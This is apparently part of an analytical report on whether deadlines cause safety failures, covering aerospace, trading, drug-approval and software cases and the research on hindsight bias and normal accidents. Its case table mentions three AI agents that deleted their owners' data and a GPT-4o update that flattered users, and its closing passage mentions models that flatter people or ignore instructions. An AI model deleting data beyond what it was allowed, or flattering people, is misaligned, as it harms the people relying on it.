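| Therac-25 | Absent | Absent | Found: the Therac-20's circuits | Absent |
| Knight Capital | Found | Absent | Found: a limit that blocks orders | Absent |
| 737 MAX | Found | Absent for MCAS | Found: a comparison of two sensors | Absent |
| Starliner, 2019 | Found, for the programme | Absent, and its manager denied it | Found: a longer simulation | Absent: it needed only minutes |
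| Starliner, 2024 | Found | Found, in part | Found, in part: fuller thruster tests | Found, in part: NASA had also accepted the risk |
| Cruise | Absent | Absent | Found: waiting for remote staff | Absent |
| GPT-4o update | Absent | Absent | Alleged: a test for flattery | Absent |
| Three AI agents that deleted data | Absent | Absent | Alleged by the owners | Absent |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Reported | Alleged by employees | Alleged by OpenAI | Absent: the main model had no release date |

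Only Challenger has official findings at every link, and the commission could question the people who were on the telephone call the night before launch. Even there, Vaughan's history shows that NASA had been accepting damaged seals for years. Investigators find it much easier to show that a safeguard would have worked than to show why somebody left it out, because they can test a brake or a circuit after the accident but can learn a manager's reasons only from messages and testimony. Some gaps in the table may therefore be due to missing records rather than a lack of time pressure.

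### Hindsight bias

Investigators also know the outcome, so they can be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after it is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments from 1975. Students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing the result. Others first read a sentence stating that one of the four had occurred, and for most of them the stated outcome was false.

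Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 per cent. A Gurka victory got 21 per cent from students who did not know the result and 38 per cent from those who believed the Gurkas had won, though all of them had the same facts. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the stated outcome seemed more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Estimates for unlikely outcomes rose the most in proportion, which is a problem for anyone judging rare accidents.

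The outcome the students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of officers learning caution from early defeats at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator reading Uber's files after the crash may be influenced in the same way, because knowing that somebody died makes a line about "bad experiences" stand out. Fischhoff found that people were largely unaware of the effect, so a sincere promise to ignore the outcome isn't much protection.

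Later studies have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. A bias of that size could tip a close judgement about a manager's motive, but it could not change the result of a thorough brake simulation from failure to success.

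Documents written before the accident, such as Boisjoly's letter about the O-rings and the Uber manager's request for a second operator days before the crash, help because their writers could not know the outcome. But investigators rarely see equally worried letters from projects that had no accident. A better check, copied from Fischhoff's design, is to give the project's files to engineers who don't know what happened, list several possible outcomes including a safe release, and ask how likely each one is. This won't work for a famous accident, but it could for most incidents inside a company.

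### Looking only at disasters

A survey by June Verner and colleagues found that the delivery date had affected the development process in 93 per cent of failed software projects. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, includes this finding in its evidence on why projects fail. The figure is hard to interpret without the matching figure for successful projects.

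Suppose 100 projects in every 1,000 fail, and a pressing delivery date shaped 93 of those failures and 720 of the 900 successes. The failure rate would then be 11 per cent with such a date and 4 per cent without one, or about three times as high. If the date had shaped 93 per cent of the successes as well, the failure rate would be 10 per cent with or without one. In both cases, most projects with a pressing date succeed.

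The cases in the table above have the same weakness, since people remember and investigate them because something went wrong. NASA may have given failures too much weight when it judged "Faster, Better, Cheaper", its policy from 1992 of building many small, cheap spacecraft. Many of the early missions met their objectives, but NASA dropped the policy after losing two Mars missions in 1999. Dillon and Madsen (2014), in *The legacy of Faster-Better-Cheaper*, ask whether NASA had been taking too much risk or over-reacted to highly visible failures.

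### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained some disasters without blaming haste. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that small failures will eventually combine into an accident in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the staff are. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack to stop or improvise. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

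Knight Capital fits this description well. The reused flag, the abandoned function, the moved counter and the missed server were each harmless alone, and the technicians could not see how they were connected. A company with the same software but no rushed deadline might have had the same accident at another time.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, objects that complexity and coupling are hard to measure and that Perrow's theory covers few real accidents. He doesn't think it explains even Three Mile Island. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had misread the situation in much the same way, but the warning never reached the Three Mile Island crew. Perrow partly accepts the point about coverage, since he classes most accidents as ordinary component failures. The theory is weakest where somebody identified the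 fault in advance, as engineers did with the shuttle's O-rings and the 737 MAX's single sensor.

A Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run dangerous, tightly coupled operations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They credit constant training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior staff to stop an operation. The political scientist Scott Sagan then tested this view and Perrow's against the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found so many close calls that he sided largely with Perrow. An organisation with a good record may be skilful or lucky, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

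The most useful reply for engineers comes from Leveson and her colleagues, who argue that complexity and coupling are partly design choices. Railway, for example, loosened the coupling between a command and its effect when it gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion requested by a program.

Haste can also create the conditions that Perrow describes. A schedule with no spare days is tightly coupled, because a delay in one task immediately leaves less time for the next. So an accident may be "normal" in his sense and still be partly caused by a deadline. An investigator can judge the deadline's role by asking whether a specific safeguard, left out to save time, would have prevented the accident.

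### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Researchers need to study many decisions, including those that turned out well, to measure how much deadlines raise the risk. They can find these in drug regulation. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had target times for completing its reviews, currently ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. The deadline depends on when the company applied, so drugs approved just before it should not be more dangerous than others unless the deadline changed the review or affected which drugs were approved then.

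Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn made this comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, using later safety problems to measure the quality of approval decisions. They found that approvals clustered just before the target dates. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious warning label, compared with drugs approved at other times.

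The estimates are imprecise, however. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, because companies withdraw few drugs and moving one or two between the groups would change the result. Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the finding in the same journal that year. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite their reply as a challenge to the robustness of the original result. Carpenter again found more safety problems after approvals made just before a deadline in a larger 2012 analysis with other colleagues, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

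Cohen and colleagues then looked at dates that carry no formal penalty. They collected 3,312 approvals in the United States between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 in other countries. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the 8 per cent or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The researchers think regulators are trying to finish pending work before these dates.

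Drugs approved in these surges later had significantly more reported adverse effects, including deaths. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reports about twice the usual number for drugs approved in December. Cohen and colleagues checked several other explanations and found that December's drugs were no more novel and that companies did not time their applications to land in December. The effect was stronger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December, as one would expect if they were catching up.

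Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure, since popular drugs attract more of them and many go unreported. The study's rough estimate is that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. It could not measure the benefit to patients who got a drug sooner, so faster approval might still be worthwhile if regulators are generally too cautious. The result also shows that asking about a penalty is a little too strict a test, because a calendar date can apparently hurry people who would lose nothing by missing it.

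Of all the statistical work on deadlines, this study applies best to AI releases. Like drug reviewers, safety testers at an AI company judge a nearly finished product by a date that has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. The effect could be larger for AI because a drug has usually been through years of human trials before its review starts, or smaller because a company can withdraw a model within a day. Nobody can yet repeat the study on AI because there is no public record of harm by model as thorough as the one regulators keep for drugs.

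### Spacecraft with short schedules

Planetary spacecraft have unusually firm deadlines, because a Mars mission that misses its launch window must wait about two years for the next. *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends* (Bitten, 2008) compares ten planetary missions with 56 that orbited the Earth. The planetary projects overran their schedules by 3.9 per cent on average, against 38.3 per cent for the others. But only 30 per cent of the planetary missions fully succeeded, compared with 84 per cent of the Earth-orbiting ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 900 times.

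A bigger worry than chance is that planetary missions are also harder, since they travel much further and some have to land. In the NASA missions that Bitten lists, planetary craft score 82 per cent on a complexity index and Earth-orbiting craft score 60 per cent. Failed missions average above 90 per cent in both groups, so complexity may explain much of what looks like the effect of a fixed date.

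David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that advises the US government on space projects, devised that index to separate the two. He ranked the spacecraft on features such as mass, power and data rate, and averaged each one's ranks into a score between 0 and 1. He then plotted the scores against development time and cost. Missions that were complex for their schedule or budget appeared in a region where many others had failed. The plot measures quality only crudely, as success, impairment or failure, and the curves drawn through it describe only time and money.

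The scheduling half of the result is fragile. In Bearden's first study, from 2000, complexity accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in development time. Smart, Fryer and Born (2001) repeated the analysis in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, using slightly different data and 14 features instead of 21, and the share fell to 7 per cent. Only half of the failed missions had a schedule or budget below average for their complexity, which is no more than chance would produce. They also found that the complexity index mostly followed the spacecraft's weight. Two of the three worked at NASA's Goddard centre, which had done well with small, quick missions, so they had an interest in defending that record. With more missions, Bitten's 2008 version of the schedule curve accounts for 72 per cent of the variation, but it still describes only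 how long complex projects take and does not show that a shorter schedule makes a given project fail.

The two Mars Exploration Rovers tested Bearden's chart. They scored 0.81 for complexity and had 34 months of development, while successful missions of similar complexity tended to take 80 to 90 months. The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?*, published before the 2003 launches, quotes *Aviation Week*'s remark that the project "sits in a sea of red dots of failure". Both rovers landed safely in January 2004. Their designers had planned for 90 days on the surface, but one rover worked for six years and the other for more than 14.

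NASA had paid to offset the short schedule. According to Bitten, the project brought in staff early, worked double and triple shifts and built extra test equipment, and its cost rose from $299 million to $420 million. Bearden had said in advance that the mission was very fast but adequately funded. So a deadline need not remove a safeguard if extra funding can pay for the testing that a longer schedule would have allowed.

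AI companies could do something similar by running more tests in parallel, provided they hire and buy early. The software engineer Frederick Brooks observed in the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later, as happened with Epstein's fictional robot. Otherwise the spacecraft figures apply poorly to AI systems, because there are few missions, each flies once, and nobody has a comparable index for AI.

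### Software teams under pressure

Studies of software teams come closest to the daily work of building autonomous systems, but many measure only speed and cost. Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, analysed projects at a technology firm with $25 billion in annual revenue. Projects with moderately tight budgets were faster and cheaper, but those with very tight budgets were slower and took more effort. Nan and Harter expected the same U-shaped curve for schedule pressure but did not find it. Both analyses held software quality constant, so the results can't show that a tight deadline is safe.

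An earlier study, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), did examine quality. It defined pressure as the share that managers cut from the team's own time estimate. It found no significant effect on quality, and calculated that projects finished soonest when managers cut the estimate by 55 per cent. The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also measured quality as lines of code per defect found in system and acceptance testing, so a team that hurried through those tests or dropped some would find fewer defects and appear to have written better software.

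Kuutila and colleagues found that most of the studies with measured outcomes associate time pressure with faster work and lower quality. Nine papers link it to lower quality and three to higher quality, but two of those three results are statistically very weak. The measures include defects, client satisfaction and the number of faults that testers find, but not injuries. The reviewers warn that journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect, which would make the findings look more consistent than they are.

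The individual results show how much depends on the task:

- In an experiment with 130 students, testers under time pressure each found fewer defects but found more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59 per cent less effort.
- In a study of software built by teams at different sites, projects that ran the most tasks at once had 47 per cent more expected defects than those that ran the fewest. Overlapping tasks are only a rough stand-in for a deadline.
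- In one telecommunications company, staff blamed time pressure for 40 per cent of defects overall and 70 per cent of those in algorithms. These are judgements made afterwards, so hindsight may have inflated them.
- In a company that sped up some of its projects, the hurried ones did not have significantly more defects.

In two experiments in the review, people short of time were more willing to report bad news and less willing to continue a troubled project, which suggests that time pressure can help with early warnings. The opposite happened at Thiokol, where managers faced pressure from a major customer as well as a deadline.

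Researchers who model software projects usually assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work, while most studies of real projects find that it reduces the work. Kuutila and colleagues suggest that both can be right over different periods. A hurried team finishes sooner by skipping reviews, tests and documentation, but somebody has to fix the resulting defects later, which for an autonomous system means after people have started to rely on it.

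These findings apply fairly directly to the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the code that checks an agent's permissions, records its commands or shuts it down. They apply less well to the model's behaviour, which comes from training rather than from code that programmers write. A reviewer with an extra week might find a missing permission check by reading the code, but would have to run the model to find out when it flatters people or ignores an instruction.
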